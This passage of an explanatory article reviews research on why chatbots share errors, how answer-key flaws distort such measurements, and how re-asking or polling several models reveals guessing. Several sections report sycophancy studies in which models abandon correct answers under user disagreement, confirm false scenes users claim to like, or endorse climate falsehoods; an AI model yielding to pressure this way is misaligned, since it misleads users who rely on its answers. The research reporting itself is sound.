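The expected share assumes that the two models fail independently, at their own error rates. It also accounts for tempting wrong options by using how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question match. In an invented example, two independent models are each wrong 20% of the time, so both are wrong in 11% of the comparisons where at least one is wrong. If wrong answers to these questions match 60% of the time, the expected share is 6.7%. An observed share of 20% would give a score of 0.14, about the average for the real pairs. A score of 0 would mean that the observed share equals the expected share.

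The leading commercial models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges that all used Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters are public, was only 0.07. The experiment does not show why, and on a second set of comparisons the errors of the Gemini judges were hardly more correlated than those of the open-weight judges. Still, a user who consults chatbots from three well-known companies may get less variety than they expect.

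Small models also share errors, even without a list of options to choose from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models answered questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the Kish formula, 30 answers with that correlation are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

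### Flaws in the measurements

All of these figures depend on an answer key, and a wrong key makes every model that gives the right answer appear to make the same mistake. Bradley checked the seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the models' answer was a good one, because either the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

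Errors in the answer key don't explain everything Bradley found. On the 160 questions that every model missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would produce, to 100%. If the key were wrong on most of these questions, nearly all the models should have chosen the same answer on most of them.

Even a few errors in an answer key can distort the average rate at which models appear to make the same mistake. Suppose that two models answer four-option questions independently and choose at random among the wrong options when they err. With a perfect key, they choose the same answer 33% of the time when both are marked wrong. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, that figure rises to 35% for models that are each right on half of the questions, 55% for models right on 80%, and 78% for models right on 90%. Accurate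 models are rarely both wrong, so the errors created by the key soon outnumber their real shared errors.

This could explain part of the link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors. The résumé test has a similar weakness, because any error in a human rating shifts every model's gap in the same direction.

Faulty test questions can account for many of the errors chatbots appear to make. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected or removed bad questions in existing tests, and the number of apparent model errors often fell by more than half. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, about 75% of the errors were on questions that were poorly written or had the wrong answer in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key reappear in later tests that reuse its questions. Chatbots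 can therefore appear to make the same mistake on two tests when the mistake is in the answer key.

Automatic marking adds its own mistakes, for example when it fails to recognise a correct formula in an unfamiliar form. The physicists who re-marked answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separated such cases, and defective questions, from real model errors. A study of shared errors needs to do the same, because a marking error that affects every model at once distorts the measured correlation between them. A test can still rank models fairly well without this separation because, as *BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out, a wrong label is wrong for every model and so has less effect on the gap between two scores.

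How often models give the same wrong answer also depends on the number of options. On a yes/no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them (5.7%). If the answer key is right, that is the minimum rate of shared error for those questions, but it can't show whether the models shared a particular false belief. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, while Helm questions have three, so in this respect the 42% agreement on Hugging Face is stronger evidence than the 60% on Helm that something draws models to the same wrong answer.

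Even with several options, a baseline of one in three or one in nine is too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models may also choose one position in the list more often than the rest. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern stayed with the letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

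*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model chooses each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still appeared to share some wrong answers and to be confident in them. But the comparison covered only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

Even independent models agree more often when they are more accurate, so Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models missed. This makes strong and weak models harder to compare, because the questions two strong models miss differ from those two weak models miss, and probably include more that are obscure, misleading or wrongly marked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

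*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation would appear even without a shared fault. If three forecasters independently and correctly give an event a 60% chance, all three will be 40 points too low if it happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't. The human range comes from a separate study, so the size of the gap between chatbots and people is also uncertain.

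These flaws make the exact size of the correlation doubtful, especially for the best models. But models' errors are still correlated when the baseline accounts for tempting wrong options, as in Tieman and Markou's study, and when the answers are open-ended numerical estimates.

### Where shared errors come from

Developers disclose little about how they train their models, so researchers mostly have to infer from the models' behaviour why they make the same mistakes. The best-documented cause is that some models are related. There are also plausible reasons why unrelated models would share mistakes, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

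The most obvious possible cause is overlap in the web text used to train chatbots. If two models learn from many of the same pages, a mistake that recurs on those pages can affect both. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's on the first Llama model (2023) both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the largest source of training text. Most leading developers have since stopped publishing such details.

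Indirect evidence suggests that models lean towards the same sources. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked models from four families questions in English about people and events in various countries. They compared the models' claims with Wikipedia pages in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more for five of the eight countries compared, and didn't reflect the local pages more for any of them. This is consistent with the models sharing English training text, though asking in English may have contributed. The study examined which claims appear and didn't trace any error to its source.

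*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes how training can make this overlap worse. Models generally produce less variety than their training data contains, a failure known as mode collapse, which amplifies biases already in the data. As a result, a claim found on most pages can end up in nearly every answer.

Human misconceptions are a special case because they make the training text wrong in a consistent direction. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a myth or misunderstanding. The models of that time often repeated the myths. Larger models generally did so more than smaller ones, although the larger ones did better on ordinary trivia. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the largest version of GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that it answered correctly. The results would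 be expected if models learned the myths from people's writing and larger models learned them better. They support that explanation but provide little evidence about how often current models repeat the same myths.

Models can also learn from other models. A developer may train a new model on an older one's answers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek openly did in 2025 when it used answers from its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A model can also pick up another's mistakes by accident if its web data includes chatbot-written text. This would create dependence between products with different makers and different base models, but how much is unknown. Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that synthetic text in training data might explain why models from different companies write alike, but they add that the cause remains unclear because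 the training details are secret. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are consistent with some hidden connection, but they don't show what it was.

Training on human feedback may narrow the range of answers further, because the model learns to give more of the answers that raters prefer. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, found that a single model's answers vary less than its training data, that changing the temperature or the prompt doesn't fix this, and that the problem is worse after feedback training. This establishes an effect within one model, but the claim that companies with similar raters and guidelines push their models towards the same answers is an inference. Where raters can recognise a mistake, feedback should remove shared errors rather than create them.

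Shared base models have the clearest effect. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a closely related language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong on Helm. When Bradley grouped models by their errors alone, Anthropic's models formed one group and most of Meta's formed another. But Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including its own base version, so even models known to be related don't always make similar errors.

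The remaining cause is that some questions are hard for every model, even without common training, as with Knight and Leveson's programs. Suppose each model gets 95% of the questions right on the easy half of a test and 65% on the hard half. Even if the models err independently on each question, their errors over the whole test have a correlation of 0.14. The score that Tieman and Markou use doesn't remove this effect, because it calculates how often two models should fail together from their overall error rates.

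Some questions are also misleading. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, each with three possible answers, removed the passage they referred to and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the question too and gave it only the answers to choose from, it still chose some far more often than others. Evidently, a model can choose a wrong option simply because it sounds like an answer, and several models could choose the same one for that reason.

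Question difficulty and shared training are hard to separate, since a question may be hard for models precisely because the text they all learned from covers it badly. Tieman and Markou found one sign that similarities between particular models matter too. They took replies to 100 open-ended requests unrelated to the test questions and measured how much one model's writing helped a compression program shorten another's, beyond any effect of using the same characters. The pairs with the most similar patterns had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared errors in this way. If question difficulty explained all shared errors, similar writing habits should not predict them once accuracy is taken into account. However, the link is modest and doesn't show which part of training produces it.

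### Questions with no right answer

Chatbots may agree on a factual question because the answer is true or because they have a common origin. If the question has no right answer, only a common origin can explain their agreement. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time.

The best-known study of such questions is the "Artificial Hivemind" paper by Jiang and colleagues. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and report detailed results for 25 models. To compare replies, they used a program that turns each one into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Replies with similar meanings score close to 1. The average score for replies from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some replies shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate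 your iPhone with our" when asked for a description of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of replies compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those similarity figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low, but two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of reply pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the level that the original paper treats as convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has collected human replies to the same requests,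 which would show how much similarity is normal.

They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the replies, and many other comparisons appeared less often. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied replies, so this is an extreme example. But a user who got the river metaphor from three of these chatbots would learn nothing from their agreement about whether it was a good one.

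Requests for advice show the same pattern. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and recorded 127,918 answers. When asked which book would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time, so two answers drawn at random would both name it about 53% of the time. They recommended computer science in 90% of answers about what to study, and an index fund in 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000. Telling the models to avoid the obvious choice mostly led them to the same second choice, but details about the user's own situation did change the answers. The experiment was one person's work and used models without a chatbot's memory or hidden instructions. An independent recount of the data found the same pattern,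 with slightly different figures.

Variety within a single system seems to be increasing. Wright and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 systems and split the replies into 70 million claims. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. Diversity has risen over the past three years in most model families, and GPT-5 had the highest score, at 2,621. The top Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and that is a low estimate. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The study measures the range of claims within each system, so it doesn't show whether different systems now agree less, but findings of sameness from older models may not hold for newer ones.

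Similar answers are not a fault in themselves. Emily Wenger, a computer scientist who studies the similarity of models, told AlgorithmWatch that people expect all models to stick to the facts. Advice that many models share can also be good. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied US investors who began using an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. They moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment into index funds relative to individual stocks, and the return they lost each year through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average. The evidence for index funds comes from their effect on investors' returns, and it would be just as strong if only one of Collier's 65 models had recommended them.

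## Asking the same chatbot again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is usually to ask the same chatbot again. Because the same parameters normally produce both answers, they tend to share more errors than answers from different model families do, as Liu found. A user can still learn something about an answer by asking again, but what they learn depends on how they ask.

### What changes and what stays the same

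A user can press "regenerate", put the question in a new chat, reword it, or challenge the answer with something like "are you sure?" Products differ in the details, but these are the usual effects:

| | Question | Earlier messages | Memory and hidden instructions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | Same | Same, minus the old answer | Same | Often the same |
| New chat | Same | None | Usually the same | Often similar |
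| Reworded question in a new chat | Different | None | Usually the same | More likely to differ |
| "Are you sure?" | Adds a doubt | Same, plus the old answer | Same | Earlier ones often still in the input |

Regenerating an answer mostly just repeats the random selection of words. Anything misleading earlier in the conversation remains, so if the user has mentioned a neighbour who takes 500 mg of labetalol, that figure may influence every new answer. Starting a new chat removes the figure unless the product's memory feature brings it back, and some products offer a temporary chat that doesn't use memory.

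A chatbot with web search may also cache recent results and reuse them instead of searching again, so five regenerated answers may all summarise the same page. If that page is wrong, all five can be wrong in the same way.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. If "What is the usual starting dose of labetalol?" and "How much labetalol do patients take at first?" get the same answer, that is slightly better evidence than two matching answers to the first question. But rewording can also change the question. If the user leaves out "starting", the chatbot may correctly give the maintenance dose instead. Asking "Is it 500 mg?" adds a number to the model's input.

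### Why variation can reveal guessing

When a fact appears often in the training text, training tends to concentrate the probability on one answer. When the text rarely or never mentions it, the model still produces something of the right form. Asked for the birthday of an obscure engineer, it will usually give a date, even if no single date has much of the probability. Several answers can show how the probability is spread, but one can't, because a date drawn by chance looks the same as a date the model gives every time. Five answers will all match only once in 10,000 tries if ten dates each have a probability of 10%, but 77% of the time if one date has a probability of 95%.

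In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method that has a model work through a reasoning problem several times and takes the most common final answer. Correct solutions end in the same number, while faulty ones tend to end in different numbers because a calculation can go wrong in many ways. The method did substantially better than greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so produces only one answer.

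Later studies found that the gains are uneven. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, cite work in which voting made models less accurate on hard questions, and other work in which extra samples helped up to a point and then hurt. A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this rise and fall in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes/no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single answer is right 65% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 66.2% of the time, a majority of five 65.4% and a majority of nine 63.3%, and the figure approaches 50% as the number of samples grows. Voting makes the model's preferred answer win more reliably, which lowers accuracy on the hard half because the preferred answer there is wrong.

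A program can easily compare final numbers, but two sentences may share hardly any words and still mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this problem with semantic entropy, in a paper published in *Nature* in 2024. Their software draws several answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, it then calculates

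H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot gives these five answers about the starting dose of labetalol:

- 100 mg twice a day
- 100 mg two times daily
- Start with 100 mg every 12 hours
- 200 mg twice a day
- 100 mg in the morning and 100 mg in the evening

The five answers are all worded differently, so a program that compared only the wording would find the highest possible entropy for five answers, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A program that compared meaning would put four answers in one group and the 200 mg answer in another, which gives an entropy of −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. If all five answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. The higher the entropy, the more likely the model is guessing.

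Researchers often grade warning signs like this one with a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. When Zhang and colleagues used agreement among samples as a sign of correctness, it scored between 0.61 and 0.85, so it is useful but far from conclusive.

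### Wrong answers that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch errors that change from one answer to the next, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They compared each greedy answer with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

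Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Asking again would therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

The temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, another answer has the remaining 10%, and a single token decides between them. At a temperature of 1, all 15 extra answers would repeat the error only 21% of the time. At 0.5, they would do so 83% of the time. The low temperature may therefore hide a model's uncertainty about some self-consistent errors.

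Tan and colleagues also tested several ways to detect errors. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
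| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

A probe is a small program trained to detect signs of error in the numbers a model computes while processing an answer. The scores here are for probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

Semantic entropy is the best of the first three methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. It does badly partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for not varying. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can be rated as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which can push the method's score below 0.5. The other methods' weaker results on self-consistent errors are more informative because the definition didn't require them. They suggest that a model's own uncertainty signals are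 often weak when it repeats a mistake.

A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That figure comes from a single pair of models, though, and the second was much larger. It doesn't contradict the much higher rates that Kim and colleagues found, because their rates exclude questions that the second model got right, while the 9.6% includes them. An ordinary user can't run the probe, which needs access to the models' internal activity.

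Zhang and colleagues looked at why samples agree when their most common answer is wrong. They used public data in which GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times per run, over several runs. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition that isn't multiple choice. For each run, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer to a question. They then simulated 50 independent draws with those frequencies and compared the agreement among them with the agreement in the real run.

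The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. So the samples mostly agree because each is a separate draw from the same lopsided probabilities. Drawing more samples gives a user a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give, but no new information about whether that answer is true.

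Such preferences can make a large vote much less reliable than you would expect from average accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the most common of the 50 answers was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting. If every question had been equally hard and the wrong answers had been spread evenly across the options, that figure would have been at most 0.6% in three of the four settings and 8.8% in the fourth.

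The simulation didn't account for all of GPT-4.1's agreement, possibly because the model's preferences shift between runs. Allowing for such shifts more than accounted for the rest. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models is harder to interpret, because their samples came from different procedures. The analysis also doesn't show why a model prefers a wrong answer.

### Asking related questions

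A user can ask related questions instead of repeating the same one. A model that has learned a fact along with related facts should get those right too, while one that has only picked up an isolated phrase may not. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a score called neighborhood consistency.

Xu and colleagues began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, the highest possible self-consistency. When they added misleading material to the input, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the input showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

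To calculate the score, Xu and colleagues wrote about eight related questions for each fact and asked the model each one ten times. The score is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. For example, if the model always gets the main question right and gets three related questions right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is the cube root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.74.

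They then took questions that the model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. In one test, the model saw a single piece of misleading discussion from other agents before it answered. Accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| OLMo 2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |
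| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |

Related questions help separate firm knowledge from fragile knowledge, but the high-scoring answers were still far from reliable. The gap between the two groups showed no clear trend as models grew from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an unknown answer is true. Every main answer in it was already correct, and Xu and colleagues needed to know the right answers to the related questions to compute the score. False statements can also be consistent with each other. In the wrong labetalol answer Warren and colleagues showed participants, the starting dose and the maintenance dose were both five times too high, so a user who compared them would have found nothing odd.

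This method is more useful when some of the related answers are easy to check. For example, someone holding a packet of labetalol can ask what strengths the tablets come in. A wrong answer would be a reason to distrust the dose the chatbot gave as well, though a right one would give only mild support for it.

### What "are you sure?" tests

Regenerating an answer shows how much the model's answers vary. Challenging an answer shows whether the model changes it when a user expresses doubt, and a model can abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one. *Certainty robustness* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the model can keep a right answer, abandon a right answer, correct a wrong answer or keep a wrong one. A challenge helps a user only if models abandon wrong answers more often than right ones.

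In some small models the results are close to the reverse. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models' answers to trivia questions. The models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced 43.1% and 41.8% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At these rates, a user who always accepted the second answer would end up with more right answers only if fewer than about 24% of the first answers were right.

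Larger models seem to change their answers less often when the user expresses doubt without claiming anything. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model. When the user asserted something false, 15% to 34% changed. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the alternative the user suggests, and finds that the alternative accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual answers. If a user writes "isn't it 500 mg?" and the chatbot then gives 500 mg, it may just be repeating the user's suggestion. The study also found that challenges without an alternative made some right answers wrong, but that neither challenging nor re-asking corrected wrong ones.

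The broadest recent test is in a report on climate information that UNESCO and University College London released in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models.

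About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so when the user first disagreed and had not yet offered any evidence. By a rough estimate, simple disagreement therefore accounted for 25 to 28 percentage points of the fall in accuracy. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, the test doesn't show how often the same models would have abandoned wrong ones. Without that rate, users can't tell how much a retraction should make them doubt the original answer.

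*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own earlier statements. In the procedure, called HAUNT, a model first writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel. It then judges whether each statement is true, without seeing the labels. Finally, a user tells the model that its two false statements describe the user's favourite scenes.

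In a test on 1,000 popular films, DeepSeek's model went along with 64.6% of its own false statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%, GPT-5 with 13.3% and Grok 4 with 11.2%. Claude Opus 4 rarely did so. These differences were hard to predict from the earlier judging step, in which DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok were all about 91% accurate at sorting true statements from false ones across the whole collection, excluding "I don't know" answers. A chatbot can thus reject a false statement when a user asks about it neutrally but accept it when the user seems to believe it.

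The form of the suggestion also matters. In a simpler trial, the user asked about a scene in which a character refers to Hitler, although only about 12% of the films contain such a reference. GPT-5 confirmed the scene for 46% of the films, and for 68% after the user insisted. It did much better with its own false statements, but that does not guarantee that it will resist other kinds of pressure. One of the researchers wrote in Stuff (2026) that it is not clear why some systems resist falsehoods better than others, or how they would respond outside the closed worlds of films and novels.

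A model that retracts an answer may have corrected a mistake or given in to pressure. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these apart, because a statement that a model labelled false may have been true. Even a retraction that ends in the right answer may result from pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses fabricated evidence to push models towards both right and wrong answers, so a model that moves to the right answer in that test has still accepted an invented source.

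A firm reply is also ambiguous, because a model that concedes less also accepts fewer valid corrections (*Correction or Manipulation?*, 2026). This may have happened in the Hitler trial, where Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only 9.2% of the films even after the user insisted, although an estimated 12% have one. If that estimate is right, Claude failed to confirm some references that exist.

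Whether a chatbot stands by its answer or retracts it when challenged, its reply may be only weak evidence of whether the answer was right. Suppose that a chatbot's first answers are right 80% of the time, and that after a challenge it retracts 5% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If it stands by an answer, the probability that the answer is right rises from 80% to 81%. If it retracts the answer, the probability falls to 67%, which means that two out of three retractions are mistakes, even though the chatbot is twice as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one.

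Asking a chatbot to reconsider can sometimes help. After Xu and colleagues misled a model, prompting it to reconsider usually recovered some of the lost accuracy. For Qwen3's low-scoring answers, the fall in accuracy shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. But Xu and colleagues had chosen questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a return to its usual answer was always an improvement. A user who doesn't know whether the usual answer is right can avoid much of the pressure on the model to change its answer by asking the original question in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer or any doubt about it.

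### Five matching answers and five different ones

Five matching answers from separate new chats are good evidence that the model isn't guessing if the question has many possible answers. On a yes/no question, a model that gives each answer half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of producing five matching answers. A low temperature also makes matches more common.

How much matching answers should raise a user's confidence depends on how often the chatbot has learned something false. Suppose it has learned the right answer to 70% of questions of a certain kind and a wrong answer to 10%, and guesses at the other 20%. Suppose also that five answers match 90% of the time when it has learned an answer, right or wrong, and 1% of the time when it is guessing. Five matching answers are then right about 87% of the time. Asking fifty times would barely help, because even ruling out guessing completely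 would raise that only to 87.5%, the share of learned answers that are right. To be more confident than that, the user needs evidence that doesn't come from the same model.

Five different answers are easier to interpret. If the question has only one right answer, at most one of the five can be right, so a random pick from them has at most a 20% chance of being correct, however well the chatbot does on other questions. Regenerating until one answer appears more often than the others would only show which answer the model is slightly more likely to give, so the user would do better to look the matter up.

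Before treating differing answers as guesses, the user should check that they really conflict. They may express the same quantity in different units, or the question may be vague or have several good answers. Answers may also conflict on one point and agree on another. If a chatbot gives five different doses of labetalol but says each time that patients take it twice a day, the user can count five matching answers on the schedule and treat the dose as unknown.

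## Putting one question to several chatbots separately

Asking chatbots from several companies the same question is the simplest way to get evidence from more than one model. It resembles the vote in Condorcet's theorem, in which each juror decides alone. But models share errors, so their agreement is always weaker evidence than agreement among independent voters, and a careless procedure can make it much weaker still.

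### How to keep the answers separate

A user checking the labetalol dose might paste the same question, "What is the usual starting dose of labetalol for an adult with high blood pressure?", into new chats in three products that run on different companies' models. No chatbot has access to the others' answers, which the user compares at the end.

Neutral wording keeps the user's guess from influencing the answers. If the question is "Isn't it 500 mg?", all three chatbots may agree with the figure, and the user will have counted their own guess three times. Asking for the dose instead of a yes or no also makes a match stronger evidence.

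Every chatbot should get the same wording, since otherwise they may disagree only because they answered different questions. But one ambiguous phrase can then mislead them all. Wording doesn't seem to be the main source of shared errors, though. When Kohli rephrased the instructions for all nine models in his panel, or reversed the order of the possible labels, the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent votes.

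New chats, with memory switched off where the product allows it, keep the user's earlier remarks from influencing all three answers.

Choosing chatbots from different model families prevents the user from counting one model twice. A chatbot's name doesn't always identify its model, but some products show which model is answering or let the user choose.

Each chatbot should also answer without seeing the others' answers, since one that simply repeats what it has read adds no evidence.

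The user should decide in advance how many chatbots to ask and keep every answer. Someone who keeps asking until two answers match and ignores the rest will find agreement on almost anything. On a yes/no question, any three answers include two that match.

### Several models or many samples of one

Liu tested panels under most of these conditions. Every model received the same instructions, solved each problem once and saw no other model's work. His main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which come from four companies.

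Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 across repeated samples of one model, 0.52 across three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 across the four families. By the Kish formula, four answers with these correlations are worth about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent votes. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking different models, even if they are from the same company. Asking models from different companies adds less, and it did not help on three of the five sets of questions behind these averages, where the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of the four families.

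AIME-2024 is a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The four models' most common answer was right on 70.0% of them. When Liu drew 32 samples from Qwen3-235B alone, the most common answer was right on only 43.3%, and samples beyond about the eighth barely improved accuracy.

That comparison overstates the panel's advantage because Qwen was one of its weaker members on these problems. Without Qwen, the other three models were right 77% of the time. Twelve samples of DeepSeek-V3.2 alone scored 63.3%, solving only two fewer problems than the panel of four. In a fairer comparison, Liu sampled each of the four models repeatedly, averaged the results, and compared them with mixed panels of the same size. The mixed panels did better by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME-2024. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

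Another of Liu's experiments gives broader support. He had Qwen3-235B solve each problem 12 times, then compared choosing its most common answer with choosing the one that most of the other models had reached separately. Using the other models gave better results on all seven sets of questions. On OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%. When DeepSeek supplied the 12 answers instead, using the other models gave better results on five sets and equal results on two.

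Going from two models to six raised the panel's accuracy from 41% to 73% on AIME-2024, but only from 96% to 99% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A user can start with two chatbots and add others only if the first two disagree, which did not reduce accuracy in Liu's tests.

### How often unanimous answers are right

A user who gets three or four matching answers needs to know how often such answers are right, which is different from how often a majority is right. The table gives Liu's results for his panel of four models. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows how often the most common answer was right when the models disagreed.

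| Questions | Most common answer right | All four agree | Right when all four agree | Right when they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 80% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 52% |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 55% |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 29% |
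| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 23% |

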